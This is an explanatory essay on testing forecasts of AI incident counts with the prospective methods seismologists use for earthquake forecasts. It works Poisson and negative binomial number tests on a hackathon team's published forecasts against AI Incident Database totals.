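# Testing forecasts of AI incident counts with the methods used for earthquake forecasts

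## How earthquake forecasts are tested, and what AI incident forecasts predict

An earthquake forecast gives the average number of earthquakes to expect in a particular area, size range and period. Since 2007 an international group of seismologists, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), has tested such forecasts by fixing them in advance and comparing them with the earthquakes that followed. A newer and much smaller body of work forecasts AI incidents, meaning harms and near harms that involve AI systems and that public databases record. These forecasts also give a number of events in a period, but nobody appears to have tested one with CSEP's methods. Whether those methods would work for AI incident forecasts depends partly on statistics and partly on how the databases arrive at their counts.

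### From prediction to prospective testing

Seismologists distinguish predictions from forecasts. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (Bray and Schoenberg, 2013) defines a prediction as the identification of a small region and a short time window in which a major earthquake will very probably occur. A forecast assigns probabilities across much broader ranges of place, time and magnitude. For decades many researchers hoped to predict large earthquakes by finding a reliable precursor, but the results were poor. In *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick*, Jordan (2006), then director of the Southern California Earthquake Center, described repeated cycles in which scientists promised the public reliable predictions and their methods then failed publicly.

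In 1997, Robert Geller and colleagues argued that nobody was likely to predict individual earthquakes reliably enough to be useful in practice. Max Wyss replied that this did not make earthquakes completely unpredictable. In *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, Zhuang and Sornette (2026) recount how a seven-week debate in the journal *Nature* in 1999 shifted the discussion from whether earthquakes are predictable to how predictable they are, and towards probabilistic forecasts and rigorous tests on future data.

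Seismologists insist on testing forecasts against future data because a researcher who already knows where and when the large earthquakes struck can choose the region, the magnitude cut-off and the model's settings to make the model seem to work, even without meaning to deceive anyone. Bray and Schoenberg mention data selection and overfitting (adjusting a model so closely to past data that it reproduces their random quirks) among the concerns that turned seismologists against after-the-fact analysis. A common remedy is to fit the model to the earlier part of the historical record and test it on the later part, which seismologists call a pseudo-prospective test. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, object that the modeller may also know what happened in the later part and may build it into the model, knowingly or not.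 A prospective test removes this problem because the events occur only after the forecast, the catalogue and the rules are fixed.

According to Bray and Schoenberg, methods that issue an alarm when a region becomes unusually active have generally proved unreliable in prospective tests. They have typically failed to beat naive methods that smooth the map of past earthquakes. A simple forecast like this, which a better one should beat, is called a baseline forecast.

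Jordan also had more mundane complaints. Journal articles usually left out information that outsiders needed to check a prediction. Researchers kept adjusting their methods, so evaluators never had a fixed version to test, and few groups had the money or the incentive to run a test for many years. Often nobody had properly specified which data would be used to judge a prediction, and people then disagreed about whether it had come true. This vagueness about data is the problem that applies most directly to AI incidents.

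The first serious attempt to fix this problem was the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project (RELM), which Jordan's centre and the United States Geological Survey set up in 2001. The organisers encouraged rival models because they hoped to learn more from competition than from a single consensus model. The modellers agreed to a fully prospective test in California, whose main contest covered the five years from 1 January 2006. *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts* (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012) calls the test the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts.

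Jordan proposed CSEP as the larger successor, open to other regions and other kinds of forecast. The W. M. Keck Foundation funded its start. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that by 2018 CSEP had testing centres in Los Angeles, Zurich, Wellington and Japan, which were testing more than four hundred models and model versions. A testing centre is mostly a set of computers and procedures for running the models where their developers cannot interfere.

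### One experiment, in order

CSEP's longest run of daily forecasts for California illustrates the procedure well. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, August 2026) analysed the run, covering 27 models, 51,625 next-day forecasts, and 597 earthquakes between August 2007 and August 2018.

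The participants first agree on which earthquakes count. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* describes a grid that divides the California region into cells of 0.1 by 0.1 degrees, about 11 kilometres from north to south, and includes earthquakes down to a depth of 30 kilometres. Magnitude classes start at 3.95 and rise in steps of 0.1 to 8.95, a deliberately generous guess at the largest earthquake California could produce, with one open-ended class above that. Each pairing of a cell with a magnitude class is a bin, so every cell contains 51 bins. Each forecast covers one day, from midnight to midnight.

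They must also agree on a catalogue, the list of events against which they will test the forecast. For California this is the Comprehensive Earthquake Catalog of the Advanced National Seismic System. Under CSEP's rules, neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret the catalogue's entries afterwards. The catalogue also limits what anyone can test. *Earthquake likelihood model testing* (Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2007), which set the statistical rules for RELM, confined the tests to quantities that earthquake catalogues define precisely and report consistently. That ruled out the length of a fault rupture, for example. The same restriction would rule out forecasts of any kind of AI harm that the incident databases do not classify consistently.

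Each modeller then supplies an expected count for every bin. An expected count is an average, so it need not be a whole number, and for a single bin on a single day it is usually tiny. An expected count of 0.0004 means about four earthquakes in ten thousand such days. If a modeller enters zero for a bin, a single earthquake there would refute the forecast. The expected counts for all the bins add up to the expected total, which statisticians write as λ (lambda).

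After that the forecast cannot be changed. Schorlemmer and colleagues describe the requirement as a full specification "with zero degrees of freedom", which leaves the modeller nothing to adjust. For the five-year RELM contest, the groups submitted their forecasts before 1 January 2006. A useful daily forecast has to take account of the previous day's earthquakes, so CSEP installs the program itself at the testing centre. The program produces a new forecast every midnight from earlier earthquakes alone, and its author cannot alter it.

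Then everybody waits, in this case for eleven years.

When enough time has passed, the testers apply consistency tests, which check whether the observed events could plausibly have come from the forecast. The simplest is the number test, which compares the total number of observed events with the total forecast. A likelihood test also accounts for where the events fell. It calculates how probable the observed count in each bin was under the forecast, and compares the overall result with the range expected if the forecast were correct. Testers also compare forecasts with one another and with a baseline, because a forecast may be consistent with the data and still be no more informative than a crude average.

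### The Poisson distribution and the significance level

No forecast will match the observed count exactly, so the testers need a rule for how much deviation to put down to chance. RELM took its rule from the Poisson distribution, which describes the counts of events that occur independently of one another at a fixed rate. If the expected count is λ, the probability of observing exactly n events is

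P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (with 0! equal to 1). Suppose a forecast gives an expected count of 3 earthquakes for some small region over a year. The probability of seeing exactly 5 is 3⁵ × e^(−3) / 5!, or 243 × 0.0498 / 120, which comes to about 10%. The other counts follow in the same way:

| Earthquakes observed | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or more |
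|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 80.1% |
| 3 | 22.4% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| 7 | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 8 or more | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A year with 5 earthquakes would be consistent with this forecast, but a year with 9 would not. Before the test begins, testers choose a significance level, usually 5%, which is the highest risk they will accept of rejecting a correct forecast. Since a count can be too high or too low, the number test allots 2.5% to each end. The testers would reject this forecast if 8 or more earthquakes occurred, because the chance of 8 or more is 1.2%. They would not reject it if 7 occurred, because the chance of 7 or more is 3.4%.

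No count is low enough to reject a forecast of 3 earthquakes a year, because even a year with none has a 5% chance under the forecast, twice the permitted 2.5%. If the true average were 1 a year, a forecaster who said 3 would almost never fail a one-year test. Passing a test on a handful of events is therefore weak evidence for a forecast. The significance level is the rate at which correct forecasts fail by chance, not the probability that a rejected forecast is wrong. A test at the 5% level will reject up to about five in every hundred correct forecasts.

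Forecasts of larger counts can be tested more precisely because the typical deviation is smaller relative to the count. In a Poisson distribution the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, λ, so the typical deviation is the square root of λ. For an expected count of 3 that is about 1.7, more than half the count. For an expected count of 300 it is about 17, or roughly 6%. These figures assume that events are independent. Earthquakes are not, because they set off aftershocks, and Bayona and colleagues point out that this makes Poisson intervals too narrow. AI incidents are probably not independent either, since a single popular product can fail many people in the same way within a few weeks.

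### AI incidents and the databases that count them

In these forecasts, AI incidents take the place of earthquakes. The most widely used definition comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the editors' practice. An allegation is enough, so the editors need not establish that the AI system caused the harm. Near harms also count, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Incident 8).

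A report is one article or filing about an incident. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AIID held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, or more than four reports per incident. Counting reports would therefore measure press attention as much as events.

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI and modelled it on aviation's practice of learning from reported accidents, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The database opened in 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it, according to the AIID website. Members of the public submit reports, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other large catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to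 gather incidents from news stories in many languages.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives yearly totals from the AIID. The count stayed under 100 a year until 2022, reached 233 in 2024 and rose 55% to 362 in 2025. The OECD's automated monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. Both series rise steeply, but a forecast that is right about one could be very wrong about the other. A database's count for a past year can also change as editors add incidents.

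Few people have tried to forecast these counts. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) extends the OECD's monthly figures to 2030 in three scenarios, which range from a decline to more than 2,500 incidents a month. *AI incident forecasting*, by the winners of a 2025 hackathon, projects that incidents could increase six- to elevenfold within five years. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, participants in *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) gave a 72.5% chance that the OECD would count between 105 and 134 healthcare incidents and hazards from February to May 2026.

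Some of these forecasts are much easier to test with a seismologist's methods than others. The OECD scenarios have no probabilities, and they cover such a wide range that hardly any outcome could count against the set as a whole. The Good Judgment question is much closer to CSEP's practice because it specified the catalogue, the industry filter, the months and the boundaries between the answers before most of the events had happened.

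*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026), a review, calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and notes that forecasting is already established in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping. It lists as an open problem which forecasting methods from other safety-critical fields could be adapted to AI. It does not mention earthquakes, and it asks for ways to make forecasts rather than test them. Jordan advised seismologists to start with testing. He thought scientists could hardly settle how predictable earthquakes are, let alone issue useful warnings, until they had agreed on how to state a prediction and how to check it. There seems to be no reason for AI forecasting to follow a different order.

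### Counting entries and counting failures

Seismologists have a much easier task in one respect, because instruments record a magnitude 4 earthquake in California whether or not journalists take an interest. Schorlemmer and colleagues acknowledge that earthquake catalogues miss small events early in aftershock sequences, and that CSEP still needs models of the gap between catalogues and actual seismicity. But the gap is modest for earthquakes of the sizes that CSEP tests, and it has little to do with public opinion.

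An AI failure has to go through more steps than an earthquake before it is counted. Somebody has to notice it and suspect that AI was involved, somebody has to publish an account, a contributor has to submit that account, and an editor has to accept it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 (84%) of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped submitting, the yearly count might well fall without any change in how AI systems behave.

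The reporting probability is the chance that the catalogue records an event of a given kind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems cause 1,000 harms a year and the database records one in five, giving a count of 200. If it later records three in ten, the count rises to 300 even though the number of harms is unchanged. A forecast of 300 would rightly pass the number test, because it predicted the number of catalogue entries. To infer from the count whether AI systems had become more harmful, we would also need to know how the reporting probability had changed.

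## The number test, worked on a published AI incident forecast

The number test needs only an expected total and an observed one. A hackathon team's forecast, posted in November 2025, gives expected yearly totals up to 2030, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) gives the observed counts. The test results below are new calculations from these published figures.

### Two scores and a cut-off

Taroni, Zechar and Marzocchi (2014), in *Assessing annual global M6+ seismicity forecasts*, give the formulas that CSEP uses. Write N_obs for the number of events observed, and F(n) for the probability, under the forecast, of n events or fewer. To get F(n), add up the Poisson probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n. The scores are then

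δ1 = 1 − F(N_obs − 1)

δ2 = F(N_obs)

δ1 is the chance of at least as many events as the testers observed, and δ2 is the chance of at most that many.

The "− 1" is easy to overlook, but leaving it out can change the result. If the forecast is 3 earthquakes a year and 7 occur, F(6) is 0.966, so δ1 is 0.034. A tester who forgot the subtraction would use F(7), which is 0.988, and get 0.012 instead. With a cut-off of 0.025, the forecast passes on the correct score but fails on the mistaken one. δ1 and δ2 both include the probability of exactly 7 events, so they add up to slightly more than 1.

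A forecast fails if either score is below 0.025, the 2.5% allotted to each end of the distribution. A very small δ1 means that a count at least as high as the observed one was unlikely under the forecast, so the forecast was too low. A very small δ2 means that the forecast was too high. Taroni and colleagues link a small δ1 to overprediction, but that looks like a slip because it contradicts their own formulas. Those formulas give a δ1 of about 0.004 when 9 earthquakes follow a forecast of 3, which was too low.

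For large earthquakes worldwide, the number test is not hard to pass. Taroni and colleagues assessed forecasts of shallow earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 and above, and counted 92, 103, 108 and 91 of them in the years 2009 to 2012. A forecaster who repeated the previous year's total would have passed in 2010, 2011 and 2012. They would have come closest to failing in 2012, when the forecast was 108, the count was 91 and δ2 was 0.053. The same method fails badly on AI incidents, whose recorded number has grown by half or more in a single year, so forecasters of AI incidents have to get the growth right first.

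### How the hackathon team made its forecast

The team counted the AIID's incidents by year from 2010 onwards and fitted a Poisson regression to the totals. In this standard method for counts, the expected number can grow by a constant percentage each year, and the actual number scatters around it. Because the count had started to climb faster around 2021, the team let the growth rate change in that year (they call this a hinge). They gave recent years more weight than early ones. They also assumed that the yearly total would keep rising, so they smoothed out any fall in the forecast.

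The forecast for 2025 needed one more step because the year was not over. The team divided the number of incidents recorded so far by the fraction of a year's incidents that the database had typically held by the same month. If that fraction were 80%, for example, a count of 240 would become a forecast of 300. A second model split each year's total among seven kinds of risk.

The median forecast is 302 incidents for 2025 and 438 for 2026. It continues to rise by about 45% a year and reaches 1,902 in 2030.

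The team gives 215 as the figure for 2025 in the text, but their table of results lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the forecast for 2025. The backtests also treat 215 as the 2024 count, so the table is almost certainly right, and the calculations here use its figures. The team got their headline figure, a six- to elevenfold increase by 2030, by dividing the ends of their 2030 range, 1,250 and 2,500, by 215. Dividing by 302 instead gives roughly a four- to eightfold increase.

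### 302 forecast, 362 recorded

Stanford HAI gives the AIID's total for 2025 as 362, which is 60 more than the forecast of 302. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 302 has a standard deviation of about 17.4, so the forecast was too low by about three and a half standard deviations.

The exact scores come from adding up the Poisson probabilities:

δ1 = 1 − F(361) = 0.0004

δ2 = F(362) = 0.9996

If 302 had been the right expected count, a total of 362 or more would have occurred in about one year out of 2,300. The first score is far below 0.025, so the forecast fails because it was too low. Any total from 268 to 337 would have passed.

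Any forecast from 326 to 401 incidents would have been consistent with the count of 362. The published forecast clearly failed the test, but it was not wildly wrong, since a forecast only 8% higher would have passed.

The forecast also fails with a lower count than Stanford HAI's. TechRound, a news site, reports a total of 346 for 2025, from a review of the database by Cybernews. With that count, δ1 is about 0.007.

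The forecast that fails, though, is a Poisson distribution with an average of 302, which is not quite what the team offered. In the global earthquake experiment, every modeller had agreed beforehand to express uncertainty with the Poisson distribution. The hackathon team had not, and its simulations allowed for a wider spread of counts than a Poisson distribution does. The team also published medians, whereas the test calls for an average. The two are nearly the same in a Poisson distribution of this size, but in a lopsided distribution the average could be noticeably higher.

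### The backtests

The team also ran backtests, in which they fitted the model to the data up to one year and used it to "forecast" the next. The published results are enough to run the number test on each:

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Totals that would pass | δ1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 73 to 110 | 0.24 | Passes |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 99 to 142 | 0.006 | Fails, too low |
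| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 176 to 232 | 0.23 | Passes |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 268 to 337 | 0.0004 | Fails, too low |

Of the three backtests, only 2023 fails. A correct forecast has three chances to fail by bad luck, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before giving a single failure much weight. A common and rather strict correction divides the cut-off by three, to 0.0083. The score for 2023 is 0.0058, so it still fails.

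The model forecast too few incidents in all three years, which makes the two passes less reassuring. Sums of independent Poisson counts are also Poisson, so we can test the three years together. The forecasts add up to 415 and the recorded incidents to 462, which gives a δ1 of 0.012, so the backtests fail as a whole. The 2024 pass also depends on the team's count of 215. Stanford HAI's total for the same year is 233, which would put δ1 at 0.0248, almost exactly at the cut-off.

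These tests are pseudo-prospective, and they have a weakness that seismologists have long complained about, which is that the team already knew the outcomes when it made some of its modeling choices. To forecast 2022, the model used only data up to 2021, but the team chose to put the hinge at 2021 in 2025, when it was clear that the count had risen sharply. A forecaster working at the end of 2021 would have had little reason to put it there. The team also tuned the width of its prediction intervals on the backtest years. A narrower setting missed 2023, so the team widened the intervals until all three years fell inside. That was sensible before forecasting 2025, but it means that the coverage of those three years is not evidence that the intervals are right.

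### Failing the test and being the worse forecast

The team compared its model with a naive baseline, the average of the three previous years scaled up by recent growth. For 2023 the baseline forecast 127.6 incidents, closer to the recorded 149 than the model's 120. The baseline's δ1 for that year is 0.035, so it passes in the one backtest year that the model fails. For 2024 the baseline forecast 160 incidents against a recorded 215, so it fails with a δ1 of about 0.00002, while the model passes easily. Over the three backtest years, the model's average error was 15.7 incidents and the baseline's was 26.4.

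Anyone choosing between the forecasts on the 2023 result alone would have picked the one that did much worse in 2024. Taroni and colleagues warn that a model can fail a consistency test and still beat a rival that passes every one. Their example is the basketball player Kevin Durant, who averaged about 28 points a game in the 2012–13 season. In one game that November he scored only 18, but nobody else on either team scored as many. A consistency test checks one forecast against the outcome and doesn't compare it with the alternatives.

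The forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 fails the test, but it missed by only 60. Assuming that 2025 would be like 2024 would have given a forecast of 215, which would have missed by 147. The failed forecast would still have been much more useful to someone deciding how many editors the database needs.

### How much of this was a forecast?

Most of 2025 was over when the team published. Atherton (2025) reported in *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly list of the AIID's new entries, that the database's numbering had reached Incident 1253 by the end of October. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the ten months to October had already passed the total for all of 2024. The forecast of 302 was therefore partly a count of incidents already recorded.

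The miss looks worse after accounting for the 2025 incidents that the team already knew about when it made the forecast. Suppose that its copy of the database held 216 incidents for 2025, the smallest number that exceeds that copy's total for 2024. A forecast of 302 then leaves 86 still to come, and the actual number was 146. The typical Poisson deviation for an expected count of 86 is about 9, so the miss of 60 is more than six deviations instead of three and a half. The ordinary number test is too lenient here because it treats all 302 incidents as uncertain, including those already recorded. If the team was working from an older copy with fewer incidents, the correction is smaller.

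The forecast of 438 incidents for 2026 is the first proper forward test of this model, because all the incidents it is tested against happened after the team had published. It still falls short of CSEP's standard in one respect, because nobody fixed in advance which copy of the database would be used to score the forecast, or on what day.

### The count for 2026 so far

With an expected count of 438, a Poisson forecast passes the number test if the total is between 397 and 479. A total of 396 or fewer would mean the forecast was too high, and a total of 480 or more would mean it was too low.

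Nobody has yet published a full count for 2026, but the quarterly roundups give the recorded date of nearly every new incident, so it is possible to count them by hand. Among the incidents that the AIID added between November 2025 and January 2026, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 13 that happened in 2026. Atherton lists another 62 for the following three months, and Atherton 91 more for May to July:

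| Added to the database | All new incidents | Dated 2025 | Dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 82 | 13 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 33 | 62 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 41 | 91 |
| Total | 365 | 156 | 166 |

The other 43 incidents happened before 2025 or have no date, so by the end of July the database held 166 incidents dated 2026.

By mid-November the front page of the AI Incident Database showed incident numbers up to 1828, 210 more than at the end of July. Even if all 210 happened in 2026, the total would be about 376, still below the range that passes. A more realistic guess is that 61% of them did, the same share as between May and July. That would add 129 incidents and bring the total to about 295.

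The forecast has not failed, however, because the editors will keep adding 2026 incidents long after December. The roundups show that after October 2025 they added a total of 82 incidents dated 2025 by the end of January, 115 by the end of April and 156 by the end of July. If 2026 follows the same pattern from a base of 295, the count would be about 377 at the end of January 2027, 410 at the end of April and 451 at the end of July. This rough projection is probably too low, since the editors have been working faster lately. But it suggests that the forecast could fail in January for being too high and pass in April because the editors had added more incidents from 2026.

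### What a failed test leaves open

If we accept the 2025 result, the 362 incidents in the catalogue when Stanford HAI consulted it do not fit a Poisson distribution with an expected count of 302. The error could be in the expected count, the choice of a Poisson distribution, or the catalogue.

The forecast failed partly because it underestimated growth and partly because it started from a lower total for 2024. The team expected the count to grow by 40% between 2024 and 2025, from 215 to 302, while Stanford HAI's totals grew by 55%, from 233 to 362. Applying the team's 40% growth to Stanford HAI's 233 gives a forecast of 327, which would have narrowly passed, with a δ1 of 0.03. This correction is crude, since a model fitted to different data might also have found a different trend. Still, the difference of 18 incidents in the 2024 totals, which is unrelated to forecasting ability, is enough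 to turn a clear failure into a pass.

The assumed spread is also suspect. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but for a forecast of 302 to pass with 362 incidents, the variance would have to be about three times the mean. That is plausible for events that come in clusters. Under the Poisson assumption, the test also becomes stricter as the numbers grow. A forecast of 91 would still pass if the recorded total were 21% higher. The margin falls to 12% at 302, 9% at 438, and under 5% at 1,902, the forecast for 2030. The model's average error in the backtests was 10.6%. A team whose errors stayed that size would pass in the early years and fail in nearly all the later ones.

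Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID's numbers keep changing, even for past years. These changes don't explain the error in the 2025 forecast, which was already too low, because additions to the catalogue widen the gap. If Stanford HAI took its figure of 362 before May 2026, the 41 incidents that the editors added over the next three months bring the 2025 total to at least 403.

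But unlike earthquakes, which occur one at a time whether or not anyone is looking, incidents can be added in groups when someone searches for them. In spring 2026, reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press, then to look for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. The roundup for May to July contains 15 incidents from Kosovo, six from 2025 and nine from 2026. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a particular place, but a number test counts all 15 in full.

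## How much the yearly count may vary by chance

Aftershocks make earthquake counts vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. In the usual model of aftershocks, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS), every earthquake, including an aftershock, can trigger others, even ones larger than itself. Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues (2009) explain in *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* that the rate of triggering rises exponentially with the magnitude of the triggering earthquake and falls with the time since it happened.

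*Forecasting the Full Distribution of Earthquake Numbers Is Fair, Robust and Better* (Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical setting for California in which each earthquake directly triggers 0.96 others on average. Those trigger more in turn, so one independent earthquake leads to a family of about 25 (1 + 0.96 + 0.96² and so on). A hundred earthquakes may therefore come from only about four independent ones, and the count will vary far more than if all hundred were independent.

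The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose events always arrive in batches of k, and the batches are independent of each other. If the expected total is μ, the number of batches has a mean and variance of μ/k. Multiplying a quantity by k multiplies its variance by k², so the variance of the total is k² × μ/k, or kμ, and batches of three triple the variance. Statisticians call variation beyond the Poisson amount overdispersion.

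AI incidents can cluster in at least two ways. One is copying, since a scam that succeeds with a cloned voice or a faked celebrity video encourages others to imitate it. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the AIID's entries, puts 329 of 426 malicious-use incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. According to the Repository, their share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A growing number of unrelated scams would produce the same figures, so the figures do not prove that the scams are connected. Fraudsters do, however, share tools and scripts.

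The other way doesn't require any link between the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* lists media attention and reporting lag among the factors that affect incident counts besides the true rate of harm. If newspapers take a strong interest in deepfakes one year, every deepfake that year is more likely to be recorded. The yearly count then varies with media attention, even if the harms are independent.

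### A century of Italian earthquakes

Italian earthquake counts are the best evidence of how badly the Poisson assumption can fail. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, divided the years from 1907 to 2006 into twenty five-year periods and counted the earthquakes of about magnitude 5 and above in each. The mean was 8.55 and the variance was 23.73, nearly three times the mean. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, about one of the twenty would fall outside its 95% limits, but four did, one of them beyond the 99.99% point.

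They then fitted a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. An extra parameter nearly always improves the fit, so they compared this distribution with the Poisson using the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better, and the negative binomial scored 117.3 against 126.2 for the Poisson. The negative binomial also fitted better over periods of one, two, three and ten years.

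The choice of distribution changed the test results. The modellers had calibrated six of the twelve available forecasts on the wrong magnitude scale. The other six passed the number test in all five decades from 1957 to 2006 under negative binomial limits, but none of them did under Poisson limits.

The most striking case is a forecast by Nanjo and colleagues of 2.78 earthquakes in five years, or about 5.6 in ten. The five decades had 15, 18, 13, 8 and 23 earthquakes. The forecast failed in four of those decades under Poisson limits and in none under negative binomial limits.

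A bad forecast seems to have passed because the assumed variance was so large. Werner and colleagues gave every ten-year forecast the same variance, 64.54, which they had measured from the historical catalogue. For a forecast of 5.6, this means a standard deviation of 8, larger than the forecast itself. Given that forecast and variance, the calculated chance of 23 or more earthquakes is about 4.5%, above the 2.5% cut-off, and the chance of none is 28%. Hardly any ten-year count could have led the test to reject this forecast. It failed under both distributions only when the testers combined 57 years of data, in which 83 earthquakes occurred and 32 were expected.

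The variance also came from the data the testers then used to test the forecasts. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that this should make the negative binomial forecasts do well.

The Californian study found the same problem. It tested a forecast of 33.55 earthquakes per five years against 24 overlapping periods, and the Poisson number test rejected the forecast in ten of them. Some periods had too many earthquakes, especially those that included the magnitude 7.3 Landers earthquake of 1992, and some had too few. The counts varied so widely that no Poisson forecast, whatever its expected count, could have passed in every period.

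### One extra parameter

The negative binomial distribution has a natural interpretation for yearly counts. Suppose that the underlying rate is not fixed but differs from year to year, with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of √α times μ. Given the rate for a particular year, the count follows a Poisson distribution. If the rate itself follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities), the counts are negative binomial, with

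variance = μ + αμ²

The first term is the ordinary Poisson variation, and the second comes from the changing rate. When α is zero the second term vanishes and the distribution is Poisson again. The probability of exactly n events is

P(n) = [Γ(n + 1/α) / (n! Γ(1/α))] × [1/(1 + αμ)]^(1/α) × [αμ/(1 + αμ)]ⁿ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The number test works exactly as before. Testers add up these probabilities instead of the Poisson ones to get δ1 and δ2, and apply the same cut-off of 0.025.

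For the Italian five-year counts, α is (23.73 − 8.55) / 8.55², or about 0.21. Its square root is 0.46, so the underlying rate varied by about 46% from one period to the next.

### How much spread the 2025 forecast needs

The hackathon team's forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 failed the Poisson number test against a count of 362. It would pass with far less overdispersion than the Italian earthquakes had. With α = 0.007, the variance is 302 + 0.007 × 302², or about 940, and the standard deviation rises from 17.4 to 30.7. The chance of 362 or more incidents is then about 3%, so the forecast passes. The smallest α that lets it pass is about 0.006. Either value means the underlying rate varies by about 8% from year to year.

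The same α, applied to the other years, gives these new results:

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Passes under Poisson | Passes with α = 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 73 to 110 | 68 to 116 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 99 to 142 | 92 to 150 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 176 to 232 | 162 to 249 |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 268 to 337 | 244 to 365 |
| 2026 | 438 | not yet known | 397 to 479 | 359 to 524 |

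Both failures become narrow passes. The limits for 2026 also widen enough to include the rough projection of 377 incidents by the end of January 2027.

An 8% allowance for variation is modest. The forecast implied 40% growth over 2024, so uncertainty of 8% in the total means uncertainty of about 12 percentage points either way in the growth rate. The team's own counts grew by 52% in 2023 and 44% in 2024, and Stanford HAI's grew by 55% in 2025. A forecaster who claimed a margin much smaller than 12 points would have been overconfident.

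But the 8% comes from treating the whole of 2025 as uncertain, when most of the year was already over. If the forecast was for 86 more incidents, and 146 followed, α would have to be about 0.085 for the forecast to pass, meaning that the rate varies by nearly 30%. Swings that large over a few months are possible, particularly if editors work through a backlog, but they are much harder to assume.

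The extra variance could come from incidents arriving in batches or from changes in the overall rate, and a single year's count isn't enough to determine which. For a forecast of 302 incidents, independent batches of three would give a variance of 906, almost the same as a varying rate with α = 0.007. The difference grows with the count, because only the variation from independent batches averages out. For the 2030 forecast of 1,902 incidents, batches of three would allow a deviation of about 8% either way, and a varying rate would allow about 17%.

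### The trouble with choosing a spread

A tester who assumes too narrow a spread will reject sound forecasts, as happened repeatedly in Italy and California. Too wide a spread lets bad forecasts pass. If AI incidents had the α of 0.21 found in Italy, a forecast of 302 would pass with anywhere from about 95 to 630 incidents. That range includes both a fall by half and a near tripling from 2024, so passing would tell us very little, and the test would have to run longer.

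The obvious solution is to measure the spread from past counts, but this is harder for AI incidents than for earthquakes. The Italian seismologists could treat the average as roughly constant over a century. AI incident counts climb steeply, so the spread has to be measured around a trend, and the answer depends heavily on which trend one assumes. The team's three backtest years, with 98, 149 and 215 incidents, give three very different values:

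- Without any trend, the variance of the three counts is 3,441 and α comes out at about 0.14. Nearly all of that is growth.
- Around a curve of constant percentage growth fitted to the same three years, the counts hardly scatter at all. The curve gives 99, 146 and 217, closer than Poisson variation would normally allow, so the best estimate of α is zero.
- Around the team's backtest forecasts of 91, 120 and 204, the squared errors add up to 1,011. The Poisson distribution leads us to expect 415. The surplus corresponds to an α of about 0.009.

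The third estimate is the most relevant to a forecaster because it includes errors in the trend, and it uses no counts from 2025. With its α of 0.009, the forecast of 302 passes at a δ1 of about 0.045. That would be a reasonable defence of the forecast if it did not depend on the 2023 error, which contributes 841 of the 1,011 in squared errors. Without that year, the squared errors are smaller than the Poisson distribution predicts, α falls to zero, and the 2025 forecast fails again.

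More years of data would help, but perhaps less than hoped. Even with twenty periods, the Italian study showed only that α was probably above 0.07, and its 95% interval had no upper limit.

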